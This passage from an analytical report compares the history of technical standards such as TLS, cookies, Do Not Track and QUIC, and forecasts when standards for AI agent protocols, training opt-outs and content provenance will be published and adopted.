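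None of the large companies has refused to change. They promised labels in 2024 and delivered them slowly and unevenly, but under the third test this would count as refusal only if the inaction lasted. Four of the five platforms improved between Indicator's audits, even before the new laws took effect. Unlabelled media is therefore widespread among the large companies but not entrenched. Their upload software deletes manifests mostly because engineers built it to shrink files, and a handful of companies could change it for billions of users.

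People who make fakes with models on their own computers can switch off any watermark and never attach a manifest, and laws on platforms or generators are unlikely to change that. Against these fakes, C2PA is useful for its original purpose of proving that genuine recordings are genuine, which depends on phone makers signing pictures and platforms keeping the provenance record.

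## What the cases have in common, and forecasts for the three AI standards

Most of the standards in the earlier cases came out years after people had begun using the technology. How long a standard took was a poor predictor of whether anyone followed it.

| Case | First deployment | Formal work starts | Publication | Response lag | Drafting time | Total lag | Changed practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
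| OSI | 1969 | 1977 | 1984 | 8y | 7y | 15y | No |
| Cookies, RFC 2109 | Sep 1994 | Dec 1995 | Feb 1997 | 1y 3m | 1y 2m | 2y 5m | No |
| Cookies, RFC 6265 | Sep 1994 | Dec 2009 | Apr 2011 | 15y 3m | 1y 4m | 16y 7m | Recorded it |
| robots.txt | 1994 | 2019 | Sep 2022 | 25y | 3y | 28y | Recorded it |
| SSL to TLS | Mar 1995 | May 1996 | Jan 1999 | 1y 2m | 2y 8m | 3y 10m | Yes |
| Signed caller ID | About 2003 | Aug 2013 | Feb 2018 | 10y | About 4½y | 15y | Partly |
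| Do Not Track | 2009 | Sep 2011 | Never | 2y | Closed after 7y 4m | – | No |
| SPDY to HTTP/2 | Nov 2009 | Nov 2012 | May 2015 | 3y | 2y 6m | 5y 6m | Yes |
| QUIC | Jun 2013 | Oct 2016 | May 2021 | 3y 4m | 4y 7m | 7y 11m | Yes |
| Post-quantum algorithms | 2016 | Dec 2016 | Aug 2024 | Under 1y | 7y 8m | 8y | Yes, for encryption |
| AI Act, EN 18286 | No clear date | May 2023 | Jul 2026 | – | 3y 2m | – | Too early |

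OSI's response time runs from the ARPANET to the reference model, though its protocols came later. For caller ID, the response time starts when faked numbers became a growing problem. Global Privacy Control is left out because California enforced it before any standards body had approved it.

The median response lag is three years and two months, and the lags range from under a year to 25 years. Published standards took a median of three years and one month to draft, ranging from 14 months to seven years and eight months. The median total lag is about eight years. If Do Not Track counts as a standard that never arrives, the median total lag is between eight and 15 years.

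The figures are biased toward famous cases, such as TLS, which everyone uses, and OSI, which failed expensively. Few people remember ordinary drafts that lapsed. Only one of the 11 efforts ended without a publication, whereas about 40% of the working group drafts that Simcoe tracked had expired or were still unfinished. The table also leaves out technologies for which nobody started formal work, so the true response lags are longer. The drafting times are more reliable, since the median is only a few months above what Huitema's sample implies for ordinary RFCs.

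### Speed and effect

Drafting time doesn't predict success. RFC 2109 was the quickest standard to draft and was ignored, while NIST's was the slowest and now protects most of Cloudflare's traffic. Response lag, the time from first deployment to the start of formal work, is a slightly better predictor. It was at most three years and four months in the four clear successes, and the two efforts that started latest, RFC 6265 and robots.txt, only documented existing practice. But an early start is not enough to succeed, since work on RFC 2109 and Do Not Track also began within two years.

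Four other explanations are worth testing: working code, control by a few firms, conflict over money, and legal force. The next table adds Global Privacy Control and leaves out three standards: the two that recorded existing practice and the AI Act standard, which is too new to judge.

| Case | Code in use when formal work began | A few firms could switch it on | Those who had to act would lose money | Legal duty | Changed practice? |
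|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| HTTP/2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| QUIC | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Post-quantum encryption | Trials only | Yes | No | Government systems | Yes |
| OSI | No | No | Some | Purchases only | No |
| RFC 2109 | Not for the new limits | Yes | Yes | No specific duty | No |
| Do Not Track | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Global Privacy Control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
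| Signed caller ID | Very little | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Conflict over money is the clearest difference between the cases. The four standards that cost their main users little all changed practice, while the four that threatened someone's income did so only partly or not at all. Conflict matters more for adoption than for drafting. RFC 2109 took only 14 months to draft because the advertising networks didn't know about it, but they fought it after publication. At the W3C the advertisers took part in the drafting, and the group argued for seven years.

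Working code helped every successful standard, but it wasn't enough for Do Not Track. Browsers were already sending the signal when the W3C began work, and recipients ignored it. When a few firms control a technology, they can speed a standard's adoption or block it. Google could move the web to HTTP/2 within a year, and Netscape and Microsoft could leave third-party cookies on.

Among the cases in the table, only legal requirements got results from companies that stood to lose from a standard, and those results were partial. A requirement also has to cover the behavior it is meant to change. GOSIP governed what agencies bought, so they bought OSI products but ran TCP/IP. California's rule on Global Privacy Control, by contrast, governs what a site does when it receives the signal.

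Nine cases can't settle the question. Google and other browser makers were behind several of the successes, so the successes are not independent. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows how each case ended. Hindsight is especially likely to distort the entries for conflict, because a firm that gave way easily looks as if it had little to lose.

### Committees against markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) models two ways to set a standard when firms want compatible products but prefer different designs. In a committee, the firms talk before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In the market, a firm commits to its own design without talking and hopes the others follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach agreement, and it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed.

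*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the basic payoffs. In a simplified example, two firms each get 2 if they sell incompatible products. If they agree on one design, the firm whose design wins gets 10 and the other gets 6. Each round of delay reduces the value by 10%.

In the market, each firm launches or waits in each round. If one launches alone, the other follows. If both launch at once, they are stuck with incompatible products. Let *p* be the chance that a firm launches in a given round, and *V* the value of being in the game.

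- Launching is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*.
- Waiting is worth 6*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)*V*.

When the firms behave alike, *p* settles at the value that makes both choices worth *V*. That gives *p* = 5/9 and *V* = 5.6. In any round, both firms launch with probability 25/81 and exactly one does with probability 40/81. The firms therefore end up compatible with probability 40/65, or 62%.

In the committee, each firm concedes or holds out at every meeting. If both concede, they toss a coin. Let *q* be the chance that a firm concedes.

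- Conceding is worth 8*q* + 6(1 − *q*).
- Holding out is worth 10*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)*V*.

Here *q* is about 14.5%, so agreement takes 3.7 meetings on average, and each firm's expected payoff is 6.3. A firm can always get at least 6 by conceding at the first meeting, so its expected payoff from the committee can't be lower than that. Caution doesn't protect a firm in the same way in the market.

The second pair of rows raises the stakes by giving the winner 12 and the loser 4.

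| | Chance of compatible products | Average rounds | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, 10 and 6 | 62% | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Committee, 10 and 6 | 100% | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Market, 12 and 4 | 32% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Committee, 12 and 4 | 100% | 10.0 | 4.2 |

Simcoe found that commercial stakes slowed the IETF. In the theory behind this finding, a committee takes almost three times as long when winning matters more.

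A coin toss at the first meeting would give each firm 8 on average, better than either route, but it would ignore the quality of the designs. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models firms that each privately know how good their own design is. Firms with better designs hold out longer, so the argument favors better designs but delays the standard. A neutral party who lets the argument run for a while and then decides can do better than either a coin toss or a committee that argues indefinitely. NIST played roughly this role, with the advantage that it could also judge the designs.

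Farrell and Saloner's third route is a hybrid, in which firms negotiate but may also act alone. They expected that acting alone might damage the committee, but found that it improves the result. SPDY and QUIC fit the hybrid well. Google launched each protocol before negotiating, and the IETF's members knew that Google's version would spread if they failed to agree. The rivalry between Netscape's SSL and Microsoft's PCT fits the committee-only route, since both firms wanted one protocol and needed a neutral place to choose it.

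OSI fits the model only partly. Its delegates were deadlocked for a long time over datagrams and virtual circuits, but they ended the dispute by putting both into the standard. Meanwhile, a rival from outside the committee took the market, a possibility the model doesn't include.

Cookies and Do Not Track don't fit the model, which assumes that both sides prefer the other's design to no agreement. Advertising networks preferred no agreement, so they had no reason to concede. Fines can give such companies a reason by making it expensive not to agree, as California did.

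Agent protocols look most like the model. AI companies gain from compatible tools, one firm moved first with MCP, and its rivals followed. Opt-outs look more like the cookie case, except that four companies have now accepted part of what publishers wanted. Publishers also can't do much on their own, short of blocking crawlers altogether. Provenance falls between the two, since social networks neither lose nor gain much by keeping a manifest.

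### Starting from how past cases ended

Reference-class forecasting starts with the record of similar projects, then considers what is different about the current one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the approach in the 1970s to correct the planning fallacy, people's tendency to base estimates on the steps in their plan and overlook how similar plans usually turn out.

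Standards groups' milestones are the main published forecasts of when standards will arrive, and they are nearly always too early. The STIR group planned to submit its caller ID standard within three months and published it after four and a half years. AIPREF gave itself less than eight months and has missed two deadlines. Web Bot Auth missed its April 2026 target, and the first standard for the AI Act came 15 months after all of them were due.

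A better starting point is Huitema's sample of RFCs. Subtracting the average 250-day wait for adoption gives a rough schedule for drafts that succeed:

| Time since adoption | Share of successful drafts published |
|---|---|
| 465 days | 25% |
| 971 days | 50% |
| 1,287 days | 75% |
| 1,621 days | 100% |

Simcoe's data suggest that about 60% of drafts succeed. For AIPREF, for example, the calculation starts from its charter on 7 January 2025 and assumes a steady pace between the points in the schedule.

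1. By 5 December 2026 the group was 697 days old. About 36% of successful drafts are out by that age, which is 22% of all drafts. The other 78% are unpublished, like AIPREF's.
2. By the end of 2027 it will be 1,088 days old. About 59% of successful drafts are out by then, or 36% of all drafts.
3. The difference, about 14% of all drafts, comes out in between. Dividing by the 78% that were still unpublished gives a probability of 18%.

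The same method gives starting points for the other groups. It is unclear whether the IETF has chartered agentproto, so its row is based on a three-in-four chance that work starts in January 2027.

| Group | Start | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPREF | January 2025 | 18% | 39% | 49% |
| Web Bot Auth | October 2025 | 14% | 30% | 54% |
| DAWN | October 2026 | 14% | 25% | 56% |
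| agentproto | January 2027, assumed | 8% | 17% | 40% |

The 60% success rate is probably too low for these groups. It comes from drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, many of them minor, and a group can abandon one draft and still publish another that serves the same purpose. The figures for 2027 are probably too high because the schedule includes simple extensions that nobody opposed.

### Whether AI changes the schedule

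AI can already do some of the clerical work. According to a note in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), co-chair Orie Steele compiled the minutes with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from the note-takers' record, the chat and the slides. But faster paperwork could save only a little time. In Huitema's sample, everything after the start of the IETF-wide last call took 214 days out of 1,200. If AI halved that, a standard would arrive about three and a half months sooner.

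Testing is a more promising use. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme took about 60 hours. A group that learns within a week that a design is unsafe may avoid a long period of developing it further, and NIST's competition spent much of its time looking for such flaws. Agents could also write several independent implementations of a draft, which would expose ambiguities early and make it easier to meet the W3C's requirement for implementation experience.

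Neither use settles a disagreement about what the standard should do. AIPREF has spent almost two years on its vocabulary, a short text that a competent engineer could implement in an afternoon. The group's members disagree about whether a newspaper may keep its articles out of AI answers and still appear in search results.

AI protocols also change while standards bodies are drafting. MCP's fifth version came out in July 2026, 20 months after its first, or roughly one new version every five months. A standards body that took Huitema's average of 950 days would see about six new versions in that time. At the agentproto meeting on 23 July, participants argued about whether to build on sessions. MCP's new version, dated 28 July, dropped them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes that version as a break with the earlier standard, particularly for services that run on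 many machines.

Reviewers are under more pressure too. Flanagan, a consultant on identity standards, wrote in October 2026 that new groups and specifications for AI seemed to appear almost weekly. She found less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect, so the two bodies compete mostly for people's attention. If AI makes drafts easier to write, the same experts will have to read more of them.

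AI probably won't shorten the wait for the standards due in 2027 or 2028. It could help more by 2030, especially with protocols whose goals people already agree on. Cheaper programming might also slow the entrenchment of existing protocols, since a company that can have an agent rewrite its connectors has less reason to resist a new version. That would give a late standard a better chance than SSL's long survival suggests, though it wouldn't help where the obstacle is money.

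### The forecasts

A formal standard means a standards-track RFC, a W3C Recommendation, or an International Standard from ISO or IEC, published by 31 December of the year given. Documents from other bodies, such as industry consortia and the International Telecommunication Union, don't count. The last column gives the chance that any standard, formal or de facto, changes practice by the end of 2028. By then ChatGPT will be six years old and MCP four, and a method that most companies have used for that long will be expensive to replace.

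| Standard | Formal by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | Practice changed by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents: identity or discovery | 15% | 50% | 80% | 60% for identity |
| Agents: messages to tools and other agents | 3% | 12% | 40% | 85% for tools, 50% between agents |
| Training opt-outs | 15% | 45% | 65% | 55% for training, 30% for AI answers |
| Content provenance | 20% | 50% | 65% | 50% |

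The estimates in the last column start from the nine cases above. The calculation adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group so that a few cases with the same outcome don't produce an estimate of 0% or 100%.

- Where those who had to act lost little, four of four standards changed practice, which gives 5/6, or 83%.
- Where they stood to lose and the law required action, two of two partly succeeded. Counting each as half a success gives 2/4, or 50%.
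- Where they stood to lose and no law applied, none of two succeeded, which gives 1/4, or 25%.

OSI belongs to none of these groups, because its main trouble was that TCP/IP already worked.

### Agents

The forecast for identity or discovery resolves yes if either Web Bot Auth or DAWN publishes its main protocol. If the two groups were independent, their starting points would combine to 26%, 48% and 80%. The 2027 figure has to be lower because an RFC published by the end of that year would have to reach its IETF-wide last call by about the end of May, and DAWN doesn't plan to submit its protocol until December. That leaves Web Bot Auth, which has missed its first target but uses a technique that engineers know well. The later figures stay close to the combined starting points. The groups share reviewers, so a delay in one makes a delay in the other more likely, but their narrow charters should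 make their drafts more likely than average to be finished.

Practice on agent identity will have changed if at least three large AI companies sign their agents' requests to websites and at least two of the largest suppliers of website filtering check the signatures by default. The estimate starts at 83% because AI companies lose little by signing. The final figure is lower because signed agents are easier to block, and some AI companies may prefer their agents to look like ordinary visitors, at least on sites that compete with them.

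To count in the messages forecast, a formal standard has to specify how agents communicate with tools or with each other. The starting point for agentproto was 8% for 2027, 17% for 2028 and 40% for 2030. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are lower than that because most people at the Vienna session rejected the proposed scope and few offered to implement the result. The 2030 forecast stays at 40% because the Linux Foundation could take a quicker route and send MCP or A2A to ISO under the new adoption process, which skips the drafting. There is no sign that its members plan to, and that route can run into trouble, as it did for Content Credentials.

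For tools, practice will have changed if the main assistants of at least four large makers can all use the same outside tool server without special adaptation. This is nearly true of MCP already, so the main risk is that a maker splits off or that old and new versions stop working together. For agents, practice will have changed if at least three large makers' assistants complete tasks with other companies' agents over one open protocol. A2A is less established than MCP, and a large platform may prefer to present every agent as one of its own tools.

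Chartering agentproto with a small scope would raise the formal estimate for messages, as would MCP's maintainers joining as editors. A second missed deadline at Web Bot Auth would lower the formal estimate for identity. A serious fraud committed through agents could raise or lower the estimates, because regulators might demand a standard quickly or companies might close their services to outside agents.

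### Opt-outs

The formal forecast resolves yes if the IETF publishes a standards-track RFC that defines a machine-readable way to refuse AI training. Kelley's token would count if the working group adopted it and took it to publication.

The starting points for AIPREF were 18%, 39% and 49%. The group has to clear the same May 2027 hurdle, and in early November its members still disagreed about AI use. In 2026, the IETF's page for the group showed that its companion draft, on attaching preferences to web content, had lapsed and had not been renewed since October 2025. These facts lower the 2027 estimate a little. The later estimates are higher than the starting points for three reasons. The disputes have narrowed to one category, which the group could drop to publish the rest. An RFC would have legal weight in Europe through the code of practice, so publishers have a reason to keep going.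 The group could also adopt a ten-page draft that four large companies already support.

Practice on training will have changed if Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all honour the same signal, and at least a tenth of the 10,000 most visited websites use it to state a preference. The companies have more or less promised the first part. The second is less certain, because the token starts with no users and depends heavily on suppliers such as Cloudflare adding it for their customers. The estimate starts at 50%, the figure for companies that stand to lose from the change and face a law in at least one large market, and the companies' announcement raises it slightly.

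A shared signal for AI answers is harder to achieve. The forecast is for whether Google and Microsoft will both honour one that lets a site keep its pages out of AI answers while staying in ordinary search results. Both companies have much more to lose here, and they have built separate controls. Britain's competition authority has already forced Google to offer such a control, which raises the estimate above the 25% for cases with no law, but the British order won't necessarily lead to a signal that works at both companies or in other countries.

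If a working group last call in the first half of 2027 ends in agreement, the chance of an RFC by the end of 2028 would rise to about 70%. If the group is still rewriting its categories at the end of 2027, it should fall to 20% or less. The first test of adoption in practice is whether Microsoft starts honouring the signal on 1 February 2027 as planned. If Meta joined, or the European Commission accepted the token as a valid reservation of rights under the copyright directive, the estimate for training would rise by perhaps 15 percentage points.

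### Provenance

The formal forecast resolves yes if ISO publishes standard 22144 or a replacement that specifies the same signed manifests. JPEG Trust doesn't count because it doesn't contain the Content Credentials text.

The record of ISO and its sister body, IEC, is patchier than the IETF's. ISO standards published in 2002 had taken 3.6 years on average. At that pace, the project that started in October 2024 would finish in mid-2028. IEC was once much slower, averaging 87 months in 1991, according to Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 paper. By 1999 it was finishing a fifth of its standards in under three years.

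This project is on hold, so the estimate also depends on when work resumes.

| Step | Publication by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Project resumes early enough | 50% | 75% |
| National bodies approve the text in time | 65% | 80% |
| ISO finishes editing and publishes in time | 65% | 85% |
| All three | 21% | 51% |

These step probabilities are judgements, and each assumes that the step before it has succeeded. The 2030 estimate allows for a cancelled project starting again under a new number. It is no higher than 65% because C2PA revises its specification often, and its members may decide that an ISO text that is always out of date isn't worth the effort. The 2028 estimate should fall to about 5% if the project is cancelled, and rise to around 75% if there is a new ballot before mid-2027.

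Practice will count as changed if an audit like Indicator's finds at least three of the five platforms labelling 80% or more of test posts made with the large companies' generators. The forecast starts from 50%, the rate for cases with a legal duty. Social networks have less to lose than telemarketers' carriers did, but to meet the threshold from their March 2026 results, two platforms would have to improve by 13 percentage points and a third by about 30.

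California's duties for large platforms begin on 1 January 2027. The first enforcement case and the next audit would each matter more than any new version of the specification. If labelling hasn't improved by late 2027, after a year under both the European and Californian rules, the estimate should drop to about 30%.

The test covers only media from large generators, not genuine photographs. The probability that most genuine photographs will carry a signed record by the end of 2028 is no more than 10%. Even if Apple started signing every iPhone photograph in 2027, billions of older phones would still be in use, and photographs would still lose their records on any platform that strips manifests.
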